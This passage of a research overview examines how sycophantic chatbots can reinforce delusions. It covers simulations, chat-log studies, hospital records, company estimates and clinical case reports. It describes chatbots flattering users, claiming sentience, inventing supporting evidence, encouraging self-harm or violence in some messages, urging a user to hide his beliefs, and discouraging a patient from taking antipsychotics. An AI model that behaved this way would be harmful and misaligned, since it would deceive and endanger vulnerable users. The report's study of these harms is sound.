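Both updates addressed real problems. Replika was responding to a regulator's concern about children, and GPT-5 was reportedly less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Keeping an older model available spares the people who depend on it from losing it, but still exposes them and new users to its faults. Users' attachment can also make those faults harder to fix. One researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

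Replika responded by restoring the old version. Its chief executive said that the only remedy was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". De Freitas and colleagues suggest that other companies could offer a history of past versions. In their experiment, though, people whose companion had turned cold still mourned it much more than people whose companion hadn't changed, even when they could go back to the old version. Restoring an old version also makes sense only when that version is safe enough to keep, so it suits a change of tone better than a fix for a dangerous fault.

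When a company can't keep the old version, it can at least plan the ending. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) combines the psychology of grief with research on how technology should deal with death. According to *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary on OpenAI's community forum, the paper recommends:

- advance notice of changes to the model
- a gradual "sunset mode" instead of a sudden cut-off
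- chat histories that users can export and read
- a review of the psychological impact before any major update.

The chatbot should acknowledge the user's feelings and help them turn to other activities and relationships, rather than keep trying to recreate how it used to be. These proposals are based mainly on public Reddit posts in English, so they are reasonable but unproven as treatments.

Advance notice gives people time to say goodbye and find other support, but it also prolongs exposure to a model that the company considers unsafe. A gradual change might be gentler, or it might make users watch their companion become unfamiliar over several weeks. Exported chats preserve memories, but Alcívar Ponce and colleagues describe users who feed them into other platforms to recreate a lost companion. The copy may comfort them, but it could also return them to the behaviour that the update was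 meant to stop, on a service with weaker safeguards.

De Freitas and colleagues want companies to test whether updates preserve a chatbot's personality, perhaps with the help of psychologists and users. They also suggest that regulators require companies whose apps foster strong attachments to explain how they will prevent harm when something changes. A company would need to write that plan in advance, because it may have only days to act after discovering a serious fault or running out of money.

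## How can a chatbot weaken a person's grip on reality?

A chatbot can weaken a person's grip on reality by repeatedly agreeing with a mistaken idea while the person hears less and less from anyone who might question it. Researchers have reproduced this feedback loop in simulations and found signs of it in real conversations. They have not shown that it causes delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Much of the literature is still theoretical. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* included seven articles on AI psychosis, six of which were conceptual.

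### From a suspicion to a conviction

Suppose a man who uses a chatbot to write reports walks into the office kitchen and two colleagues stop talking. He wonders whether they want to get him fired, and that evening he describes the scene to the chatbot. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) describe a similar progression in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*. People often begin with mundane tasks, come to trust the chatbot because it is useful, and gradually raise more personal matters.

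If a man tells a chatbot that he suspects his colleagues are plotting against him, it may reply that his instincts make sense, where a friend might have suggested a harmless explanation, such as that they were planning his birthday. Such sycophancy comes partly from the human ratings that companies use to train models. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) points out that people tend to prefer information that supports what they already believe, so their ratings can teach a model to agree with them.

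He then asks how such plots usually work. Language models can produce plausible but false statements, so the chatbot might list "classic warning signs" that no research supports. The chatbot's agreement makes him more confident, and its invented facts give him reasons he can repeat.

Over the next few weeks he tells the chatbot about an unanswered email and a moved meeting. The plot is now part of the text that the model continues, and a memory feature can carry it into new conversations. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) uses the term "hyperpersonalized generation" for replies that elaborate on a belief using the user's own history and concerns. The paper cites media reports of a man who asked ChatGPT to check a food receipt for hidden messages. ChatGPT claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend and intelligence agencies.

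Human-like talk makes such replies more persuasive. People treat a speaker's confidence as a clue to accuracy, but a chatbot can sound just as fluent and confident when it is wrong.

The man's wife thinks he is reading too much into things, so he stops discussing the plot with her. By now he describes it as a fact. Research that Augustin and colleagues cite suggests that models agree even more readily when users sound certain, so his conviction makes the chatbot more likely to agree again.

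Emotional dependence can strengthen this loop. Agreement is more persuasive when it comes from a trusted confidant, and someone who takes every worry to a chatbot has fewer chances to hear other views. A warmer chatbot can also be more agreeable, as Kirk and colleagues found when they made their model warmer. But the loop can also occur without dependence. Dohnány and colleagues cite a general-knowledge experiment in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes in people's beliefs better than seeing it as conscious.

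Dohnány and colleagues simulated the loop with two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One played a user with some degree of paranoia, worried about an incident at work. The other played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Across 300 ten-turn conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that the loop can occur between language models, but it is weak evidence about how a real employee would react.

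### What the user brings

Most people who use chatbots don't become delusional, so the chatbot's behaviour can't be the whole explanation. Isolation is one likely contributor. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) cites older research that found isolated people have less access to other, more ordinary explanations of strange experiences. Mood may influence which explanation they settle on. Anxiety tends to go with beliefs about persecution, and elation with beliefs about having a special mission. A chatbot that mirrors the user's mood could reinforce either kind of belief.

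People with psychosis also tend to reach confident conclusions from little evidence, so a few agreeing replies may persuade them more than they would persuade someone else. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) reviewed 35 sources and found that psychiatric history, drug use, disturbed sleep and prolonged chatbot use came up repeatedly. Some of those sources were opinion pieces or reviews of media stories, so the list records what observers have noticed but doesn't measure how much each factor raises the risk.

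Losing sleep to a chatbot could harm someone even if every reply were sensible. A person predisposed to psychosis who stays up for three nights talking to a chatbot might also have become ill if they had spent those nights gaming. The illness may also come first. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, and that this use then makes their condition worse.

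### How much is agreement worth?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows where the man's reasoning goes wrong. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the idea is true, divided by how probable it is if the idea is false. Suppose the man initially gives the plot a 5% chance, which is odds of 1 to 19, and thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if the plot is real. Six agreements double the odds six times:

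1/19 × 2⁶ = 64/19, or a probability of 64/83 ≈ 77%

The table shows how his belief depends on the weight he gives each agreement. All the numbers are invented.

| How much likelier he thinks agreement is if the plot is real | After 1 agreement | After 3 | After 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Twice as likely | 10% | 30% | 77% |
| Three times as likely | 14% | 59% | 97% |

If the chatbot agrees whether or not a suspicion is true, its agreement carries no information, so the top row is correct and he should still put the chance of a plot at 5%. If it agrees with 95% of true suspicions and 90% of false ones, six agreements should raise his estimate to only about 7%. Even with an honest source, doubling the odds each time assumes that each agreement reflects new evidence, but six replies to the same story provide little.

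The bottom row represents a person who trusts the chatbot more, as someone emotionally dependent on it might. He also loses a check on his belief when he stops consulting his wife. Suppose she would agree with 80% of true suspicions and 40% of false ones. She would then be three times as likely to disagree if the plot were imaginary as if it were real, and hearing her disagree once would cut his belief from 77% to 53%. Hearing a second, equally reliable person independently disagree would cut it to 27%.

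### A formal model of delusional spiralling

The man made an obvious mistake by trusting a source that always agrees. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether someone who reasons perfectly could still be misled. Their simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% sure. Each round of conversation has four steps:

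1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.
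4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the reply was impartial.

The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Each report changes her odds by a factor of 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), so she reaches 99% once the reports favouring the falsehood outnumber the others by 12.

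In the model, spirals were very rare with a fully impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and at 100% half of the users spiralled. The chatbot supports whatever the user has just said, which makes her more likely to say it again, but it isn't trying to persuade her of anything false. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals, so agreement added to the harm done by false information.

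Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. When the chatbot could report only true evidence, spirals became less common but did not disappear, because it could still choose the truths that suited the user. Spirals fell much more when the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often it was. This user remained at some risk when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, but at higher rates the flattery became easy to detect. With both remedies together, the risk still rose with sycophancy, and selected truths misled the informed user more than invented evidence did, probably because the selection was harder to spot.

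The title's phrase "ideal Bayesians" needs qualification. The type of user who spirals most often reasons perfectly, but from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. The informed user is a fairer test, and she does far better. A real person who ignored the chatbot or asked a doctor would also be safer than a simulated user with no other source, so the results are not the upper limit on human resistance that the paper takes them to be. The model is good evidence that sycophancy can produce false certainty in people who are neither stupid nor ill, particularly if they are isolated, but it can't show how often this happens.

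### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A single update can change how sycophantic a chatbot is. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It later explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

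Dohnány and colleagues call this kind of problem proxy failure, in which a company trains a model on an easily measured substitute for what it really wants. A thumbs-up shows that a reply pleased someone, but not whether they lost a friend a month later over a belief the reply encouraged.

The episode shows that training choices affect sycophancy and that a company can reverse them quickly. It doesn't explain most reported spirals. The faulty update was live for only a few days, and many of the spirals lasted for weeks or months.

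### What the chat logs show

The most detailed evidence from real conversations comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Stanford University. The team collected 391,562 messages from 19 users whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Many of the users came from a support group, the Human Line Project. The researchers drew up 28 labels for types of message, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient" or "the user expresses isolation". A language model applied the labels to every message, and the researchers checked a sample of 560.

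More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, telling one person that an insight was the kind that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP". Chatbots often rephrased what the user had said, extended it, and called it unique and important. In 21.2% of their messages, chatbots implied that they were sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages.

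All 19 users expressed a romantic or platonic bond with their chatbot, and all treated it as sentient at some point. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, but people who were already absorbed may also have been more likely to express it.

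About half of the logs included pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half included discussions of AI sentience. One person began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing it was a sentient version of a character. Some users feared that a company would erase a companion they believed was conscious, and the researchers thought this fear contributed to delusions about AI developers. One of these users talked of killing OpenAI employees and later died by suicide.

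The chatbots responded inconsistently when users expressed thoughts of suicide, self-harm or violence. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. The paper reports in most places that the chatbots encouraged these thoughts in a third of cases, but one passage gives the figure as 17%.

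These figures describe severe cases but can't show how they differ from ordinary use, because the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group. Similar praise could be nearly as common in conversations that harm nobody. The automatic labels also matched the human majority only 77.9% of the time in the sample. Most conversations were with GPT-4o, but those with the newer GPT-5 also contained sycophancy and delusions.

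### Who influences whom?

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used logs from the same 19 users to test whether users and chatbots influence each other. The study estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds that later messages would also be delusional, and how quickly this effect faded. A model that included the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the data much better than one that left it out.

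A delusional message from a user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first and lasted nearly twice as long. Both effects are short, but they accumulate when delusional messages follow one another closely. The table shows how often the accumulated influence was substantial.

| Source of influence | Messages influenced | Odds of delusion at least 1.65 times as high | Odds at least 7.4 times as high |
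|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's earlier messages | Chatbot's | 47.1% | 25.8% |
| Chatbot's earlier messages | User's | 30.3% | 0.8% |
| User's earlier messages | User's | 28.3% | 2.8% |
| User's earlier messages | Chatbot's | 12.5% | 3.2% |

The chatbot's own earlier messages were the strongest influence. Once a chatbot has endorsed a theory, the endorsement is part of the text it continues. A chatbot's consistency with its own mistakes may do more to keep a delusional conversation going than sycophancy towards the user, which is the focus of public debate. Starting a new conversation could therefore help, unless the app's memory or the user brings the old material back. One person in Moore and colleagues' study pasted the same ritual message into many conversations to restore the chatbot's personality.

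Mehta and colleagues caution that one message predicting another doesn't prove that the first caused the second. A sleepless night could make a user more delusional for hours, and the chatbot's replies would reflect that. In addition, about a third of the user messages that the software marked as delusional were not delusional according to most human raters. The software also read the three preceding messages as context. A delusional chatbot reply might therefore have made the software more likely to label the user's next message delusional, which could make the chatbot look more influential than it was. The study supports the feedback loop, but less firmly than its very large statistical difference suggests.

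### Four roles a chatbot can play

The feedback loop may describe some cases of "AI psychosis" well and others hardly at all. Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous therefore classify cases by the chatbot's role. Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, explains the four roles in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). Only the third example below is real.

| Role | What the chatbot does | Example |
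|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them | A person who was unlikely to become ill starts using a chatbot and develops delusions |
| Amplifier | Worsens an existing condition | Someone managing a mental illness well stays up all night in a simulated romance, sleeps less and withdraws from other people |
| Coauthor | Helps develop a story that encourages risky action | A British teenager broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had affirmed his claim to be an assassin |
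| Object | Becomes the subject of the delusion | A person developing schizophrenia comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers |

The distinction affects what would happen if the person lost access to the chatbot. The person in the last example would probably still develop schizophrenia, while the one in the second might recover with sleep and company. A chatbot can also have several roles at once, for instance if it agrees that it has supernatural powers and tells the user to act on that belief.

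Torous considers the catalyst role very rare and the other three more common. The catalyst role is also the hardest to prove, because a media report may omit a family history of psychosis, and a first psychotic episode can begin without chatbot use. Augustin and colleagues conclude that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

### Air looms, radios and chatbots

People have built delusions around new technology for more than two centuries. In 1810, John Haslam described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that people were controlling him with an "air loom" powered by magnetically charged gases. In *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, Bokhari, Osman and colleagues (2026) trace such delusions from the air loom to hacked phones and algorithms. Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000 show that delusions of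 outside influence and control became more common after radio and television arrived. Some patients who had never used the internet had delusions about it.

On this view, technology supplies the content of a delusion, but something else causes the illness. In an American programme that treated people with psychosis between 2016 and 2024, 104 of the 201 patients with delusions had delusions about technology, and the odds of having them rose by about 15% a year. The figures would look the same if the number of people becoming ill each year stayed constant and more of them had delusions about phones instead of demons, so they don't show that phones were making more people psychotic. Similarly, an increase in delusions about chatbots would not show that chatbots were causing more delusions.

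The historical argument is much weaker against the feedback loop itself. A psychiatrist can truthfully tell a patient that the television isn't talking to them, but a chatbot does talk to its user, remembers what they said and may agree that they are under surveillance. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, accept this difference despite their title. They see the phenomenon as familiar psychopathology in a modern form, but say that interactivity could change the risk by making it easier for a technology to collude with a delusion.

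Two people can also come to share and reinforce the same delusion. Psychiatrists call this folie à deux, a term Dohnány and colleagues borrow for their title. Augustin and colleagues accept the comparison with chatbots only as a metaphor, because a chatbot has no beliefs of its own to pass on. A human partner also gets tired, goes to work or eventually objects, whereas a chatbot can continue the same conversation at any hour for months.

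## How often do clinicians see this, and is the chatbot the cause?

Clinicians rarely record cases of psychosis that a chatbot seems to have made worse. Researchers at one large American medical centre found 28 such cases among 215,712 mental health patients over more than three years. The true number is probably higher, because staff don't always ask about chatbots or note the answer. Doctors have also described a few patients in detail, and in some of those cases the chatbot clearly encouraged the delusion. None of these cases proves that the patient would have stayed well without the chatbot.

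### The Vanderbilt records

According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee turned to its records after they noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, then read the notes and discarded accidental matches. This left 73 people in three groups:

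- 28 whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, which the study calls AI psychosis
- 28 whose delusions featured AI, but whose notes did not mention them using a chatbot
- 17 who had used AI for something harmless, such as finding recipes.

The 28 patients with AI psychosis make up 0.013% of the 215,712 people who received mental health care, or about one in 7,700. The rate among people with psychosis must be higher, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 215,712 had a psychotic disorder. If one in 20 did, for example, the rate among those patients would be about 0.26%.

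Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of the patients whose delusions merely featured AI and 18% of those who used AI without harm. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. This is plausible, but staff may also take a fuller history from patients they have never met, and so hear more about chatbots.

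The researchers also sorted the 28 patients by the four roles that Flathers, Roux and Torous proposed. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients, become the object of a delusion in six, and triggered symptoms in three who had been healthy. They assigned nobody to the fourth role, coauthor, and one patient fitted none of the four.

Seventeen patients were in a first episode although only three had been healthy before, because a first psychotic episode is often not a person's first mental illness. Twenty-five of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, and 16 had previously stayed in a psychiatric hospital. Someone with long-standing depression who develops delusions for the first time would count as a first-episode patient, but not as previously healthy.

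The split between "amplified" and "triggered" is only as reliable as the notes, because the researchers had no chat logs. The two people who classified the chatbot's role agreed in 83% of cases. The study also defined AI psychosis as chatbot use that worsened psychosis, which made amplification the most likely finding.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases date from after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That period covers a little over half of the study, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases in it. Bergson and colleagues note that the model was known for sycophancy, but they don't claim it caused the increase. Many more people were also using chatbots by then, and clinicians had begun to read about AI psychosis in the news. Clinicians named ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 patients' notes.

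### The Danish records

A Danish team looked for a wider range of harms in the records of 53,974 patients treated by the Central Denmark Region's public psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched nearly 11 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings suggested by ChatGPT. They found 126 patients whose notes contained at least one of these words.

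Chatbot use seemed to have harmed the mental health of 38 of these patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The harm involved delusions in 11 patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and eating disorders in five. Mania, depression, anxiety, obsessions and several other problems accounted for fewer than five patients each.

A chatbot can contribute to some of these problems even when its advice is good. UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* describes a woman who worries constantly about her health and sees a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). When she describes an ache to ChatGPT, it tells her that the ache sounds normal and which symptoms would need a doctor, but she asks the same question 20 times a day. A relative would notice the pattern and might stop answering.

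The Danish notes also describe 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to learn about their illness, talk through problems or feel less lonely. Another 20 used them for practical tasks. The notes contain nearly as many hopeful cases as worrying ones, but neither number measures whether chatbots made patients better or worse. A patient may find a chatbot comforting without improving, or discuss a delusion with one without deteriorating.

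The search must have missed most chatbot use. The 126 patients were only 0.23% of the total. If one in ten patients had used a chatbot for anything during those years, there would have been about 5,400 users, and the search would have found only about 2% of them. Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only "Replika" or "an AI". The researchers warn against reading their figures as a rate of harm.

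### What the companies count

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* notes that the same person can also count towards OpenAI's estimates for suicidal thoughts and emotional attachment.

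OpenAI's figure describes people who seem ill while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 0.5% of users have a condition that can cause psychosis or mania, and that in a given week one in seven of them writes something that reveals symptoms. The rate would be about 0.07% even if ChatGPT had never made anyone worse, so 560,000 can't be read as a count of people whom ChatGPT has harmed.

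Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has measured something closer to a chatbot's influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for "disempowerment", in which reliance on an AI undermines a person's own judgement. One form is reality distortion, in which the conversation leaves the user with a less accurate picture of the world. According to Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, software examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In 0.048%, the software found signs that distortion had occurred.

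Reality distortion is a much broader category than psychosis. A person can have a badly mistaken idea about their partner or their health without being delusional. The potential for disempowerment was highest in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, and low in technical ones such as software development, which made up about 40% of use. The Decoder's *Daddy, Master, Guru* reports that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic doesn't know why. The model may have changed people's behaviour, or the users themselves may have changed or become more willing to discuss sensitive subjects.

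### Why the rates can't be compared

Three of the four rates below are almost the same, which is a coincidence.

| Source | Counted out of | Period | What counts as a case | Method | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | 215,712 mental health patients | About 40 months | Psychosis that chatbot use worsened | Researchers read staff notes | 0.013% |
| Aarhus University | 53,974 psychiatric patients | About 33 months | Any apparent harm to mental health | Researchers read staff notes | 0.07% |
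| OpenAI | ChatGPT's weekly users | One week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Software sorts messages | 0.07% |
| *Who's in Charge?* | About 1.5 million Claude conversations | One week | Severe potential for reality distortion | Software sorts conversations | 0.076% |

The figures differ most obviously in their denominators. Hospital records cover people already in treatment, many of whom may never have used a chatbot, while OpenAI's figure covers chatbot users, most of whom have probably never seen a psychiatrist. Anthropic counts conversations instead of people. If everyone had 20 conversations a week, 0.076% of conversations could mean that 1.5% of users had one affected conversation each that week, or that 0.076% of users had only affected conversations.

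The methods also err in opposite directions. Staff notes miss patients whom nobody asked about chatbot use, while software that scans hundreds of millions of people can wrongly flag many of them, as with OpenAI's estimate of emotional attachment. At OpenAI's rate, about 151 of Vanderbilt's 215,712 patients would show signs of psychosis or mania in a single week, whereas the researchers found 28 cases of AI psychosis in more than three years. Both figures could be accurate, because ChatGPT doesn't necessarily worsen the symptoms of a patient who uses it, and a doctor can treat those symptoms without hearing about the chatbot.

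Bergson and colleagues nonetheless write that their estimate "converges with" OpenAI's. Their 0.013% is close to OpenAI's 0.01%, but OpenAI's figure is a share of messages. OpenAI's share of people is five times as high as Bergson's estimate, and an exact match would not make the two figures any more comparable.

The two hospital rates are loosely comparable, at least for delusions. The 11 Danish patients with delusions were 0.02% of the total, close to Vanderbilt's 0.013%. This suggests that psychiatric staff in two quite different health systems recorded such cases about equally rarely, though we can't tell from these rates how many cases they missed.

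### What clinicians told The New York Times

Asking clinicians directly can uncover cases that a keyword search would miss. In January 2026, The New York Times reported on the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) summarises their accounts as overwhelmingly negative, though some clinicians said chatbots helped patients practise skills or gave them a non-judgmental sounding board.

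In the previous year, a forensic psychiatrist in California had evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges. In two of those cases, chatbot use had intensified the person's delusions before the crime. A psychologist at Vanderbilt had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI, including some with no history of mental illness. Some of these patients believed a person they loved was sending them secret spiritual messages.

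These accounts show that many clinicians have seen the problem, but not how common it is. Clinicians with a striking case are more likely to answer a reporter, and two out of 30 defendants is weak evidence about patients in general. The same patients can also appear in several sources. The Vanderbilt psychologist's seven patients may be among the 28 in the hospital's records, and the healthcare worker in the inquiry who believed her dead brother was communicating with her is almost certainly the woman in the best-known published case.

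### A woman who looked for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). She took a prescribed stimulant for her ADHD, had never had psychosis or mania, and had a good understanding of how language models work. After being on call and losing about 36 hours of sleep, she began using GPT-4o, at first partly for mundane questions. She also asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

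During another sleepless night, she gave ChatGPT details about her brother and told it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and said that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

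A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother. Her delusions resolved with an antipsychotic, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she resumed long conversations with ChatGPT. Three months after the first episode, she lost sleep while travelling by air and the delusion returned. By then ChatGPT was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

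Pierre and colleagues conclude from the chat logs that the chatbot helped form the delusion in the first episode, in a way that a television or radio could not. They suggest that its role in the second may have been more coincidental, because that episode arose largely without its encouragement. Sleep loss and stimulant use preceded both episodes. However, the second episode doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause of the first, because a belief it had already helped build may have needed less encouragement to return. A psychiatrist who wasn't involved in the patient's care told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

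### A man who thought he had completed life

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case in which the other likely causes are even stronger. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history came to a London emergency department about a week after taking psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had since slept about five hours in total over six nights and spent much of his time talking to ChatGPT. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that scientists should study it.

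He later gave his doctors a transcript. When he asked whether he had "completed life", ChatGPT told him that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked about mania, it said that people with mania usually lose insight into their condition, and treated his question as a sign of strength. It gave some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also suggested ways to promote his revelations and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that emergency doctors had prescribed.

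He refused the drug and cited the chatbot's advice. This is the most direct evidence of influence in either case, because it concerns a specific decision and he gave his reason at the time. Doctors then detained him under mental health law. He agreed to take the antipsychotic in hospital, and over two weeks he slept normally and his grandiose ideas faded. Staff had also restricted his access to ChatGPT and given him other treatment, so nobody can say how much any one measure helped. He later stopped the antipsychotic again and still recovered.

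Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of his illness and call the chatbot's contribution speculative. The man described the episode as a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". He wrote that he had used AI reliably for years and had come to trust it. During the episode, he wrote, he became attached to it and ignored his family, friends and doctors. In his account, he became emotionally dependent and lost contact with reality at the same time, within days.

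### A Danish student

A case that Danish psychiatrists published in August 2026 is harder to attribute to causes other than the chatbot. A student in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use, was finishing his master's thesis with ChatGPT's help. About three months before he was admitted to hospital, he uploaded roughly 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer felt so accurate that he began to confide in the chatbot intensively.

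Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT repeatedly agreed with these ideas and urged him to hide them from people who wouldn't understand. He continued the conversation in hospital, where staff paid little attention to his use of ChatGPT. Seven months after he left, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

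His psychiatrists agree with him that the illness would not have occurred without ChatGPT. The order of events supports this view, since his intensive use began before his family noticed a change. But he was also under considerable stress, with both parents newly ill and another close relative dying. Sleeping less is a common early sign of mania, and his family noticed it when the change began, although his smartwatch showed about eight hours of sleep a night. The case makes it more plausible that a chatbot can trigger such an illness, but he might have become ill that spring anyway.

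### A survey of young adults at risk

Published cases describe people who have already become ill. In July 2025, Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25, most of whom had probably never had such an illness. Participants completed a 21-item questionnaire about unusual experiences, such as odd beliefs or fleeting hallucinations, and how much these distressed them. A high score means that a clinician should take a closer look, but it is not a diagnosis.

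Of the 846 participants who had used AI, 241 scored in the elevated-risk range. People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried AI, but those who had tried it used it more often and in more personal ways.

| Share of AI users who | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use it several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| See it as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% |
| See it as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
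| Say it can reveal that they are special, unique or powerful | 28.2% | 8.8% |
| Say it gives them facts about how others are working to harm them | 17.0% | 3.1% |

The last row suggests that some people at risk take suspicions to a chatbot and come away with what they regard as evidence. But the survey didn't record the chatbots' replies, so we can't tell whether a chatbot agreed with the suspicion or gently questioned it, which would be a help.

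Some of the link between risk and strange experiences with AI also comes from overlap between the two questionnaires. The risk questionnaire covers odd beliefs and the AI questionnaire covers odd beliefs involving AI, so a suspicious person will tend to score high on both. Not every item on the AI questionnaire describes a delusion. The item at-risk users endorsed most was that AI is at its core an attempt by powerful people to control the world, which many people would call a political opinion. Among at-risk users, 30.7% agreed with it, as did 14.7% of low-risk users.

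Buck and Maheux surveyed people only once, so they can't tell whether frequent chatbot use increases unusual experiences or whether people who have such experiences use chatbots more. But their results show that the people who might be most susceptible to a sycophantic chatbot are not avoiding chatbots.

### Four explanations

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at UCSF and co-author of the report on the woman whose brother had died, prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" because it doesn't assume a cause. He has a patient who takes many showers when becoming manic, which is an early sign of the mania rather than a cause. In López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Sarma suggests that heavy chatbot use could similarly be a symptom, or that it could trigger an illness, worsen it or bring it on sooner. Something else could also cause both the illness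 and the chatbot use.

| Explanation | What happens | Evidence that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot triggers the illness | A healthy person becomes ill after intensive use | The Danish student; three Vanderbilt patients |
| The illness drives the use | Symptoms appear first, then use rises | A 19-year-old whose psychosis came first |
| Each worsens the other | Symptoms and use escalate together | Eighteen Vanderbilt patients; the man with mania |
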